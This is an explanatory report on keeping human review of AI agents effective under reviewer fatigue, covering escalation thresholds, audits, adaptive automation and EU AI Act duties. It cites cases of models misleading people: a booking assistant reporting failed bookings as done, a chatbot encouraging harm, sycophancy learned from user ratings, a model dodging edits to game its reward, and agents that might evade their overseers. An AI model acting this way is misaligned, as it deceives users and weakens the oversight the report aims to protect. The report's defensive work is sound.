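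The company can limit that weakness by sending some actions to a person regardless of the check's result, starting with those that could cause the largest losses. For example, a manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Reviewing a small random sample of the actions the check allowed would show what else it was missing.

### Steady errors, responsibility and practice

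An automated check doesn't get tired, and auto mode's block rate held steady through Anthropic's test sessions. But an automated check also repeats its mistakes. A tired reviewer might miss a dangerous command once and catch it the next day, whereas a classifier that misjudges the command could let it through for thousands of users until someone corrects the rules or the model.

It can also be unclear who is responsible for an action that no person approved. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, give the team's principle as "You land it, you own it", where landing a change means adding it to the shared code. The team wants the least human review that doesn't increase incidents or the number of changes it has to undo. The principle works if the owner has a real chance to inspect the change, but it works less well for a command that sent a password to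 a stranger an hour ago, before the user had a chance to refuse it. If nobody noticed the leak, it might not appear in the incident count either. Before a company lets a check approve a type of action, it should name the person who will answer for that decision.

Reviewers also get less practice, which matters if overseeing agents already erodes the skill it requires, as Mitchell and colleagues argue. At the ratio in OpenAI's illustration, the hypothetical company's 1,000 actions a day would lead to only three requests for human review in ten days. In each case, the check would have rejected the action and the agent would have found no safer alternative. To prepare reviewers for these cases, the company could have them judge a few ordinary actions each day before seeing the check's result.

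## How adapting to the reviewer can weaken oversight, and how to detect it

A company that adapts escalation to its reviewers will usually see fewer requests, shorter queues and less irritated staff. All of this could happen while oversight gets worse, so the company also needs to measure how the change affects the number of harmful actions.

### Thresholds that rise and stay up

Suppose the hypothetical company's agents escalate any action with an expected harm above $50, which sends the reviewer 80 requests a day. Each busy week, the harness raises the threshold by 10%, and nobody lowers it afterwards. With six busy weeks a year, the threshold passes $100 during the second year, and the 60 daily actions with an expected harm of $100 stop reaching the reviewer. For the reviewer whose catch rate falls slowly, the harm averted drops from about $21,800 a day to $18,000, although nobody decided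 to accept more risk.

Escalation thresholds rise more easily than they fall because too many requests are easier to notice than too few. A reviewer who gets too many harmless requests complains. But once the harness stops escalating an action, nobody can refuse it, so the record contains only approvals and actions that seemed to go well. Software that learns from this record will seldom lower the threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests learning thresholds from behaviour, so that an agent stops asking about web searches if the user always approves them. This is reasonable for searches, but the same rule for deletions would stop the prompts after a long run of safe deletions, when the user may already have stopped reading the prompts.

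*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns when to check in from a developer's past decisions. Five approvals of changes to a minor file make Hedwig less likely to ask about that file in later sessions, while three refusals make it more cautious. In the evaluation, an approval rate of 90% or more also led Hedwig to infer that the developer wanted fewer check-ins. A reviewer who refused 2.8% of requests at random would meet that threshold as easily as one who refused the same share after reading every request.

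Hedwig guards against this by letting developers inspect its thresholds, revoke a permission, and set hard limits that apply whatever it has learned. The researchers tested it on 11 file changes, using an invented history of decisions by a cautious developer. Hedwig asked about all four changes that a language model judged to need a check, and about two others. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written instructions, asked about two of the four. After an invented history of permissive decisions, Hedwig still asked four times, although the language model judged that no check was necessary. An agent can therefore learn from approvals without giving up all its check-ins, but two short tasks with invented developers can't show what months of careless approvals would do.

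There is some evidence of drift among hospital staff. *Is it safe to conduct interventional research?* (English and Vincent, 2026) argues that staff under pressure take shortcuts they know are risky. They may return to good practice if the pressure eases, but if it continues and nobody sees any harm, the shortcuts come to seem acceptable. This is a viewpoint article, mainly about hospitals with few resources, and it doesn't measure how often shortcuts persist.

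Practice can also change while the stated rules stay the same. *Impact on mortality of prompt admission to critical care* analysed 12,380 bedside assessments of hospital patients. Staff recommended critical care for 37.2% of patients when the unit had at least two empty beds and 35.8% when it had none. But the share actually admitted fell from 37.6% to 25.0%, although patients were equally ill when referred. Similarly, a company's policy might require review of risky deletions while the harness lets more and more of them through without it, so the company should check what its agents actually escalate.

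But these figures compare full units with emptier ones, so they don't show that the working threshold stayed high after beds became free. Deaths within 90 days didn't clearly rise when units were full (31.6%, against 30.0% with spare beds). A New York study, *Triage of Patients Consulted for ICU Admission During Times of ICU-Bed Shortage*, did not confirm earlier reports that units short of beds admit fewer and sicker patients.

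The simplest protection against drift is to have the threshold return to $50 at the end of each busy week unless someone renews the increase and gives a reason. Reviews should compare the threshold with the original $50, because every step would look small if compared only with the previous week. People can also use a high volume of requests to get something past a tired reviewer. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as a concern.

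### Staff shortages that nobody sees

Now suppose the company's agents do twice as much work. At the original threshold they would send 160 requests a day, which take eight hours to review, but the reviewer still has only four hours. If the harness escalates only the 80 riskiest, the reviewer clears the queue every afternoon, and a manager who looked at waiting times would conclude that one reviewer was enough. At the original threshold, the manager would have seen a backlog of 400 requests after a week and recognized the shortage.

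A hospital ward that raises few concerns can mislead managers in the same way, because its patients may be well or staff may not have had time to check them. Staff on general wards check vital signs by hand at intervals, whereas monitors in intensive care run continuously. *Patients and staff perspectives on hospital ward strain*, a systematic review published in 2026, explains that overwork on general wards is therefore harder to measure and tends to show up as missed observations and delayed escalation.

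The company can keep the shortage visible by counting how many actions would have exceeded the original threshold. In this case the harness would report 160 a day, of which a person reviewed 80. Reviewing the other 80 would take four more hours. Each has an expected harm of $100, for a total of $8,000 a day. A second reviewer with a catch rate of 84% would avert about $6,700 of that, which a manager can compare with the cost of hiring one.

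This count also helps distinguish a staff shortage from an improvement in the agents. The count at the original threshold will fall if agents propose fewer risky actions, but will stay at 160 if only the threshold has changed. The count could also fall because a new model gives every action a lower risk score, so the company should rescore a fixed set of old actions whenever it changes the scoring model.

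English and Vincent consider it unfair and pointless to criticise staff for shortcuts that poor working conditions force on them. A company that finds its reviewers approving carelessly should look at their working conditions before blaming them.

### Reviewers who lose skill and context

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues explain it, the more a system automates, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about the current situation, which leaves the operator badly prepared for the rare occasions when the system needs help. Adapting escalation could make this worse, because the few requests that still reach a reviewer are likely to be the hardest.

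A skilled reviewer can still make a bad decision if they lack context. A programmer who knows databases well might approve the deletion of an old table, not knowing that an agent had moved live customer records into it the day before without asking. More training in databases wouldn't prevent this, but a short record of the agent's unreviewed actions might.

Mitchell and colleagues cite studies that link sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance, and another in which developers became "cognitively distant" from the code they had to review. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This research makes a loss of reviewing skill plausible, but it doesn't measure whether people who see few approval prompts for months catch a smaller share of harmful ones. In Shukla and colleagues' survey of 21 experienced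 users of coding agents, 12 were concerned about losing their understanding of their own code, but their answers don't measure any actual loss of skill.

Some people expect users to learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent's overseer has to follow a plan while the agent carries it out. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These are reasons the skill is hard to learn, but they don't show that people can't learn it. The nurses in Philadelphia became very good at predicting which alarms mattered, though they could see the patients for themselves.

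To keep reviewers in practice, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI, and rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. Sending reviewers more routine requests would be a poor alternative, because repeatedly approving the same software test takes no judgement and may habituate them to approving. For context, reviewers could start each session with a list of what the agents did without asking. The harness should build that list from its own log of actions, because an agent's summary might leave out a relevant action.

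### Agents that learn what tired people approve

The effects described so far could occur even if the agent never changed. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which tired approvals change the agent:

1. A reviewer who is tired, or has lost track of the work, approves a request because its explanation reads fluently.
2. The developer treats the approval as evidence that the agent did well.
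3. The developer uses such evidence to train the agent.
4. The agent becomes more likely to produce whatever gained approval, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim.
5. Reviewers find less in these requests to make them stop and think, so their next approvals are even less reliable as training data.

The loop can arise whenever there is a gap between what people approve and what they would have approved after proper scrutiny, even if the developer doesn't intend it and the agent doesn't know that anyone is tired. Mitchell and colleagues call it a "potential" loop. Evidence supports some steps of the argument, but the effect hasn't been measured in deployed agents.

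Developers use people's reactions as training data. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on how to reward coding agents, gives rules for inferring from a conversation whether a user was satisfied. Accepting a result and moving on counts as positive, as does building on the agent's code, while an "okay" that only introduces the next task counts as neutral. Under these rules, a user who accepted code without reading it would still count as satisfied.

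The closest case in a deployed product comes from Cursor, which makes programming tools. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor trains its Composer model on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the training penalised bad code but not code it never wrote. The share of responses containing edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Composer had learned to ask too much, whereas Mitchell and colleagues worry about requests that discourage scrutiny. But the case shows that training on users' responses can change when an agent asks, for reasons unrelated to whether it needs the person's input.

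Mitchell and colleagues object to the idea that better training will eventually make reviewers unnecessary, because training on human preferences depends on the judgement of the same people whose attention is failing. They would train on reviewers' approvals only if someone checked those approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality.

### Experiments on training with human feedback

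In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human judgements teaches models to mislead people. They trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a simulation of human raters scores highly. They gave people three minutes to judge answers about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After the models were trained, people accepted more of their wrong answers, by 24 percentage points for the stories and 18 for the programs, while the models became barely more accurate.

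That result is weaker than it looks. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code. They found that the simulated rater never saw the story and that the model saw too little of it to answer 86–88% of the questions. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they no longer found the model scoring higher while getting worse. They corrected only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the part with human judges.

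The flaw may still be instructive for approval prompts. A rater who can't see the story can reward an answer only for sounding convincing. A reviewer who sees a short description of a command, but not the files it affects, is in a similar position. Training on that reviewer's approvals could therefore reward persuasive descriptions even if the reviewer is alert.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that feedback from a model's own users gives the model an incentive to mislead them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). A booking assistant learned to say that a failed booking had succeeded. A therapist chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in users who would reward it, even when they were just 2% of all users. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly missed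 the change. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking.

In that experiment the model could identify susceptible users. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a model can't, in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They trained a small language model on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 online forum posts in which people asked whether they were at fault in a dispute.

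For every 10-percentage-point increase in validation-seekers' share of the training population, the share of at-fault posters whom the model told they weren't in the wrong rose by 3 to 4 percentage points. The model could still distinguish at-fault from blameless posters as well as before, but it had become more likely to tell any poster they weren't in the wrong. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. False reassurance rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked for honesty and 13 points for those who made no request. When the researchers told the model during training what each user wanted, it mostly reassured the validation-seekers and was stricter with the others.

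If tired reviewers affect training the way validation-seeking users did, an agent that can't tell who is tired would learn to write less careful requests for everyone, including rested reviewers. An agent that can tell might give its weakest explanations to the reviewers least able to question them. The experiments used conversations with simulated users, not approval prompts, so this is only a reason for caution. Still, it suggests that fatigue estimates should go to the harness, which decides when to escalate, and be hidden from the agent. Hiding them would not be enough if the developer still trained the agent on approvals from tired reviewers.

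### Auditing actions that nobody reviewed

To find out whether a new threshold lets more harm through, someone has to examine a random sample of the actions that agents did not escalate. Suppose another company's agents carry out 1,000 actions a day, 20 of them harmful. It raises its threshold, with these average results per day:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the reviewer | 200 | 40 |
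| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Requests refused | 6 | 1.2 |
| Actions that nobody reviewed | 800 | 960 |
| Share of those that were harmful | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Harmful actions that nobody reviewed | 4 | 14.4 |

The approval rate hasn't changed, which is a warning sign. The reviewer now sees only the riskiest actions, 14% of which are harmful instead of 8%, so careful reading should have lowered the rate. A manager might wrongly take the steady rate to mean that the reviewer is doing as well as before with a fifth of the work.

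An audit would have to be large to detect the rise from 0.5% to 1.5% reliably. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, the number of audited actions needed in each period is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With these shares, n is about 1,550 actions per period. At three minutes each, auditing them would take 78 hours, which is nearly all the time a reviewer has in four weeks at four hours a day. An audit of 300 actions per period would detect the rise less than a quarter of the time.

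Sampling only the newly released actions takes much less work. If the 800 actions that were never escalated are as safe as before, the 160 newly released ones contain about 10.4 harmful actions a day, or 6.5%. An auditor who spent ten hours examining 200 of them would find about 13 harmful ones, giving a 95% confidence interval for the harm rate of roughly 4% to 11%. The company still needs a smaller random sample of everything else, in case its risk scores miss a whole type of harm.

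Auditors should see what each action actually did, and they shouldn't know which threshold applied at the time.

A higher rate of harm among unreviewed actions doesn't by itself prove that the new threshold was a mistake. Raising the threshold always lets some riskier actions skip review, but the reviewer might have approved them anyway. If all the refusals after the change are correct, 18.8 of the 20 harmful actions now go ahead each day. If all six daily refusals before the change were correct too, only 14 went ahead then. But if the reviewer was so overloaded that only one of those six refusals stopped anything harmful, 19 went ahead before, and the new threshold removed 160 reviews a day without letting more harmful actions through.

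### Keeping some work on the old threshold

Comparing two periods can also mislead because agents, tasks and staff change over time. The company can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which work stays on the old threshold.

A random 10% of tasks might stay on the old threshold. The reviewer in the example would then get about 16 extra requests a day, about one of them for a harmful action. The reviewer's decisions would show how people judge actions that would otherwise go ahead without review, and would include some refusals for software to learn from. But this arrangement can't show whether fewer requests make people more careful, because the same reviewer would handle both kinds of task under the same lighter load.

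To test that, the company should randomly assign whole weeks to one threshold or the other. Habituation may take time to fade, so the company could exclude the first days after each switch from the analysis. Wu and colleagues' survey of developers lists an untested hypothesis that people review less closely as requests pile up in a session. Randomly assigning weeks would also test this on real work.

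Measuring the rise from 14 to 18.8 harmful actions a day directly would take a random audit of about 11,000 actions under each threshold. If the company instead assigns the thresholds at random, and agents propose equally many harmful actions under both, the threshold under which reviewers stop more of them must let fewer through. The company then only has to check the refusals, about six a day under one threshold and one a day under the other. In the example, a few days under each threshold would usually reveal the difference, but real workloads vary enough to justify several weeks. The company should count a refused action only once if the agent tries it again, and weight each action by the loss it would have caused.

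Both groups of weeks need the same staffing. English and Vincent describe an "infrastructure effect", in which clinical trials improve patients' results partly because they bring in extra staff and equipment. A company that assigns an extra engineer to watch its new threshold may see good results that disappear when the engineer leaves.

### Checking how the agent asks

Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether an agent's style changes as its reviewer shows signs of fatigue. The harness could record the length of each request, how confident it sounds and whether it mentions the main risk, then compare these measures with the number of requests the reviewer has already answered. Wording may also change for reasons unrelated to the reviewer's fatigue, such as when an agent edits code in the morning and installs the finished program in the afternoon.

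A replay can separate these explanations. The company gives the agent the same proposed action twice, once with a record of a fresh reviewer and once with a record of long hours and quick approvals, and compares the requests the agent writes. If the second request regularly leaves out a risk that the first mentions, a difference in the work can't be the reason. The agent might behave differently if it recognises the test, so the company should also look at real requests.

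The timing of requests needs a similar check. If risky requests cluster late in a session, the agent may have learned that they get approved then, or the task may end with its riskiest step. To distinguish these, the company can compare when each action first became possible with when the agent asked. It should also chart how often agents ask, since Cursor caught Composer's evasive questions by monitoring how often the model made edits.

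### What would count as evidence that adapting helped

A randomised comparison can still give the wrong result if it measures whether people are pleased. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic (eager to please). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which probably contributed. Before the release, it compared versions with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new one, and its other evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it and began to withdraw it three days later.

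Reviewers might likewise prefer a threshold that rarely bothers them. Better evidence that the adaptation helped would be that:

- reviewers stop more harm under the new threshold than under the old one in randomly assigned weeks, with the same staffing
- audits find less total harm among the actions that went ahead, counting both those that reviewers approved and those that nobody saw
- reviewers catch a larger share of equally difficult seeded tests when they receive fewer requests, and still do so after several months
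- the threshold returns to its original level after busy periods, or managers see how many hours of review they are going without
- the agent describes the same action equally fully to a fresh reviewer and a tired one.

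## Who may change the escalation rules

Suppose the company has found that 80 requests a day is a suitable load for its reviewer, and one Monday its agents produce 160. The company could raise the escalation threshold, slow the agents or call in a colleague. Who makes that choice partly determines what happens to the extra 80 actions.

The agent could judge how its reviewer is coping and ask more or less often. The harness could follow fixed rules that the agent can't alter. Or a person, either the reviewer or a manager, could change the settings.

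| Who adjusts | Information available | Speed | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | The task, its own next steps and the answers it has received | Seconds | Approval lets it finish the task, and training may have rewarded that |
| Harness with fixed rules | Number, timing and results of all agents' requests, but nothing outside its records | Seconds | None of its own, but the rules reflect the priorities of whoever wrote them |
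| Reviewer | The work and, to some extent, their own tiredness | Whenever they have a moment | Fewer interruptions, and finished work if the agent is doing their job |
| Manager | Staffing, deadlines and costs, but little about individual requests | Hours or days | More output at lower cost, though the manager may have to answer for any harm |

The agent is the worst candidate to change the escalation rules, because adjusting its own escalation requires it to predict what an overseer is unlikely to inspect. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict this could choose plans, explanations or timing that keep problematic behaviour from being noticed.

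People have conflicts of interest too. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody oversee work if they benefit from its approval, but a programmer who supervises their own coding agent always benefits. A manager with a deadline may also find reasons to ask for fewer reviews.

### Adaptive and adaptable automation

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have debated a similar choice for decades. They call automation adaptive if the system changes how much it does, and adaptable if the person makes that change. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* also describes a mixed form, in which the person and the computer each suggest changes for the other to approve.

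*Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the basic trade-off. Changing a setting gives operators more work when they are already busy, so they sometimes don't bother. If the system makes the change itself, it spares them that work but can distract or disorient them.

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tested both kinds of automation in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, which reports two experiments with 40 students each. The students had to keep a moving target centred, manage fuel tanks and watch for faults at the same time. In the second experiment, half could press a key to have the computer take over the target for ten seconds. Each of the others received the same schedule of takeovers as one of these students, but had no control over it.

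The students with control rated their workload at 73.5 on average, compared with 60.5 for those without. Their fuel levels were 43% further off target. Since both groups received the same help, the extra burden probably came from deciding when to ask for it. Most students with control used the automation only about 7% of the time.

This experiment supports the objection that an overloaded person has no attention left for adjusting settings. But the students had to decide again every ten seconds, whereas a reviewer might set a threshold once a week. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against asking reviewers to manage their load during a session than against letting people set the rules beforehand.

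In the first experiment, the computer took over based on the student's brain activity. These students reported about 20% less workload than the students who pressed a key, but did not perform significantly better. They also performed no better than students who received the same takeovers at times unrelated to their own brain activity. But the brain-based system seemed to help students who tended to trust automation too much keep track of the situation.

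In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) compared automation that responded to how well people were doing with automation that changed after a set time. They likewise found no significant difference in people's performance, but the first group had significantly more changes to deal with. If simple schedules work about as well as systems that track each person's condition, a company has little reason to start with the more complicated systems.

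The case for adaptable automation rests mainly on awareness and control. Perceptronics Solutions (2007) describes "delegation interfaces", which let a person choose when to give tasks to automation, much as a supervisor instructs a subordinate. O'Hara and Higgins report that operators generally prefer to make the changes themselves. They also cite research on aircraft automation that found people often don't know a system has changed mode. Similarly, a reviewer who didn't know that the threshold had risen could take a drop in escalations to mean that the agents were doing nothing risky.

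Asking people before automation takes over their tasks may help them stay aware of the situation. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for the US Army in which 24 army aviators did several simulated flight tasks at once. When a model predicted that the workload would be too high, the computer either took over a task or offered to and let the aviator decide. Aviators understood the situation better when they had the choice, and the extra decision did not clearly raise their workload.

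The aviators also trusted the automation more, but part of the evidence for this was that they spent less time looking at tasks the computer had taken over. That may be efficient for a pilot with other things to watch, but if a reviewer checks agents' actions less, that could be the start of the problem.

Reviews disagree about whether adaptive automation reduces workload. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming with Technology*, concludes that it reliably does, and that people's trust in it is healthier when they can see the changes and quickly override them. O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation tended to reduce workload compared with doing everything by hand, but to increase it compared with automation that never changed. Most of the studies used inexperienced participants and simplified tasks.

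Experts also disagree. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo proposed in 2007 that adaptive systems should at first either ask permission for a change or announce one that the operator can stop, and should act without permission only for safety. Steinhauser and colleagues proposed in 2009 that the system should control the changes, and that people should be able to step in when it misjudges the situation. O'Hara and Higgins discuss both approaches and favour the first for now because measurements of an operator's condition are still unreliable in real control rooms.

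Agents can usually wait, so a harness can relieve an overloaded reviewer by slowing the agents down, without making any of the reviewer's decisions. Pilots don't have this option because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so someone or something has to take over the work that an overloaded pilot can't do. Slowing the agents down is safe enough to automate in most cases, which answers the objection about attention. Allowing more actions without review is a different kind of change, and a person can decide on it outside the session.

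### A policy for the example company

Under the company's policy, the harness and the reviewer may each slow or pause the agents at any time. Only a named manager may relax the rules to let more actions go ahead without review. The agents may not change any of the rules. The costs below assume that review costs $60 an hour.

1. Some actions always need a person, whatever their risk score and however busy the reviewer is. The list covers payments to new or changed account numbers, deletions that nobody can undo, customer data sent outside the company, and changes to the logs or to the escalation rules. This protects against wrong risk scores and against thresholds that have crept up. The cost is delay: if the reviewer works from one to five, a request that arrives at six waits 19 hours unless someone is on call.
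2. Each day the harness picks four actions at random from those below the threshold and holds them for review. They may reveal a type of harm that the risk scores miss. Reviewing them takes 12 minutes, or $12 a day.
3. The reviewer receives at most 20 requests an hour from all agents together, including random reviews and seeded tests. A batch that takes nine minutes to review counts as three requests. This prevents overload. But four random reviews and about two tests leave room for only 74 of the 80 requests that the $50 threshold produces, so the company pays a colleague $18 a day to review the other six.
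4. When eight requests are waiting, or the hour's 20 are used up, the harness stops agents from starting tasks that are likely to need approval. They can still do work that needs no approval, including emergency actions that the company has approved in advance. Overload then causes delay instead of unreviewed actions, even if an attacker or a faulty agent caused it.
5. The harness logs every change to the rules and shows the reviewer a one-line notice with the new setting, the reason and the end date. This prevents changes that nobody notices, and costs the reviewer a few seconds each time.
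6. Every relaxation expires within a week. The manager can renew it by recording a reason and the latest seeded-test results, but after two renewals someone outside the team has to agree. This stops temporary changes from becoming permanent. It costs perhaps ten minutes a week, and the agents may slow down if a relaxation lapses while the manager is away.

The fourth rule causes the most delay when the shortage lasts. If the agents need 160 reviews every day, half of those actions will wait. A second reviewer for four hours would cost $240 a day, or $3 for each delayed action. If the company let those 80 actions through without review, it would save the $240 but allow about $6,700 a day in harm that review would have prevented.

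The fourth rule also needs separate thresholds for stopping and restarting. O'Hara and Higgins warn that an adaptive system can switch back and forth when a measurement stays close to its trigger. If the agents stopped at eight waiting requests and restarted at seven, they might stop and start every three minutes. If they restarted at four instead, the reviewer would have at least 12 minutes of steady work before the next change.

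Four random reviews a day are too few to find rare problems reliably. Over 20 working days they cover 80 actions. If 3% of the actions below the threshold are harmful, the chance that the 80 include at least one is 1 − 0.97⁸⁰, or about 91%. If 1% are harmful, the chance is about 55%, so the company still needs larger audits. The four-review minimum applies every day, whereas the floor on human work in FALCON applied to an average over many sessions.

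Random reviews may also keep people alert to failures. O'Hara and Higgins describe a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) in which an automated engine monitor eventually failed. Participants who had periodically done the monitoring themselves were about 66% better at detecting failures afterwards. They were not professional pilots, and O'Hara and Higgins found no other study that directly tested this effect. Four reviews a day is also much less practice than a period of full manual control.

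The notices in the fifth rule should be short. In the army experiment, displays that explained the automation's state and reasoning increased workload, and aviators understood the situation better without them. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues) found that more information helped people use automation accurately, but that letting them choose how much to see was no better than a fixed setting. The company could show everyone the same line, such as "Agents paused at 8 waiting requests; they restart at 4", and keep the details in the log.

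If the harness proposed a relaxation to the reviewer, it would add another approval prompt when the reviewer was busiest. The reviewer might also accept a bad proposal. In an experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, which O'Hara and Higgins describe, students running a simulated life-support system followed wrong automated advice in about half of the cases where they could have done so. A manager who decides the next morning has more time and can see the test results.

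A programmer who works alone has no such manager. They could choose the rules before starting work, and if they relax a rule during a session, the change could expire when the session ends. A permission granted at midnight to finish a task would then not apply the next day, and the programmer would have to decide when rested whether to grant it again.

### Whether to use signs of fatigue

Suppose a programmer with no hourly limit has approved 60 requests in an hour. The harness could tell them this, or it could start sending fewer requests without telling them.

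A message lets the programmer correct a wrong conclusion, for example by explaining that 50 of the requests were for the same software test and one minute each was plenty. If the harness acts silently, the programmer can't object, and may not realise actions are now going ahead without review. Even silently holding requests causes confusion, because the agent appears to have stopped for no reason.

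A warning that appears every hour will soon be as easy to dismiss as any other prompt, and a tired person may click past it. It should therefore come with an action that doesn't depend on the reader, such as a ten-minute hold on new requests. The message could say, "You have approved 60 requests in an hour. New requests are on hold for ten minutes," so that the programmer knows the reason for the delay.

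The message should also report the count rather than a diagnosis. Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, notes that the physical signs of workload, fatigue and stress overlap, so a system may detect that something has changed but not what. Even correctly predicting that someone is about to make a mistake doesn't show that a particular intervention would help. Vogl therefore argues that an estimate of a person's condition doesn't authorize a system to act. People have to decide beforehand which responses it may use, and these should include doing nothing.

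Vogl identifies another problem with systems that continually update what they treat as normal for a person. If an exhausted reviewer spends a month approving requests in 40 seconds each, a harness that learns from that month will treat 40 seconds as normal. The company can avoid this by comparing the reviewer with a fixed reference, such as their results on seeded tests during a period of light work. When there is too little data to show whether a reviewer is tired, the harness should keep to the hourly maximum, since missing data isn't evidence that the reviewer is rested.

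Heart monitors and eye trackers would add little for most companies. O'Hara and Higgins report some success with physical measurements, but readings can change quickly and ordinary movement interferes with them. Taking these measurements is also far more intrusive than counting requests, and the experiments described above give little reason to expect better decisions from it.

Even counts of a reviewer's work are personal data. The company can limit the harm by collecting only what the rules require, letting reviewers see their own figures, and deleting individual records after a month but keeping pooled team results. The change log should record "second reviewer called in: limit reached", not that a named person seemed tired. Reviewers should also know before they start what the harness records and that nobody will use it in appraisals.

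Fatigue estimates should stay hidden from the agents, so the harness can notify an agent that its action is on hold without revealing whether the reason is a full queue, a break or a decline in the reviewer's test results.

### What law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose job applicants or help banks assess credit. An agent that edits help pages would usually not be high-risk.

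Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the systems operate, and to keep their automatic logs for at least six months.

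Neither article sets a maximum number of requests. But a reviewer who gets 72 seconds for a three-minute review doesn't have enough time to use their authority to refuse, so a company could hardly claim to be providing the necessary support.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to uses such as recruitment and credit from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A company should check the current consolidated text for its own type of system before relying on these dates.

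A company's monitoring of its reviewers could fall under the Act even if its agents don't. The high-risk list includes AI that allocates tasks based on workers' individual behaviour, or that monitors and evaluates their performance. A harness that counts to 20 under a rule written by people probably doesn't qualify as AI. A model that estimates how tired each reviewer is and uses that to distribute requests might, and the employer would then have to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using it.

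Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Its introductory text says that fatigue doesn't count as an emotion, and gives the example of systems that detect tired pilots and drivers. A camera used to detect frustration would be harder to justify.

The 2026 guidance on agents supports parts of the company's policy. CISA and its partner agencies recommend approvals for high-impact actions, which corresponds to the first rule. Singapore's framework is more relevant to overload because it calls for regular audits of whether human oversight still works. Seeded tests could provide evidence for those audits.

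More specific guidance on changing the level of automation comes from older industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines for reviewing control rooms, which O'Hara and Higgins reproduce, recommend that designers define in advance what the person and the machine each do, and give operators controls for changing that division. If the system can make changes itself, it should warn operators early enough for them to override the change, identify what triggered it and confirm that it has happened. The US Federal Aviation Administration's standard adds that such changes shouldn't come unexpectedly or when the user may not want them. O'Hara and Higgins say official guidance doesn't yet explain where to set the trigger or how long each setting should last. The company therefore has to work out its figures of eight requests, 20 an hour and one week from its own records and tests.
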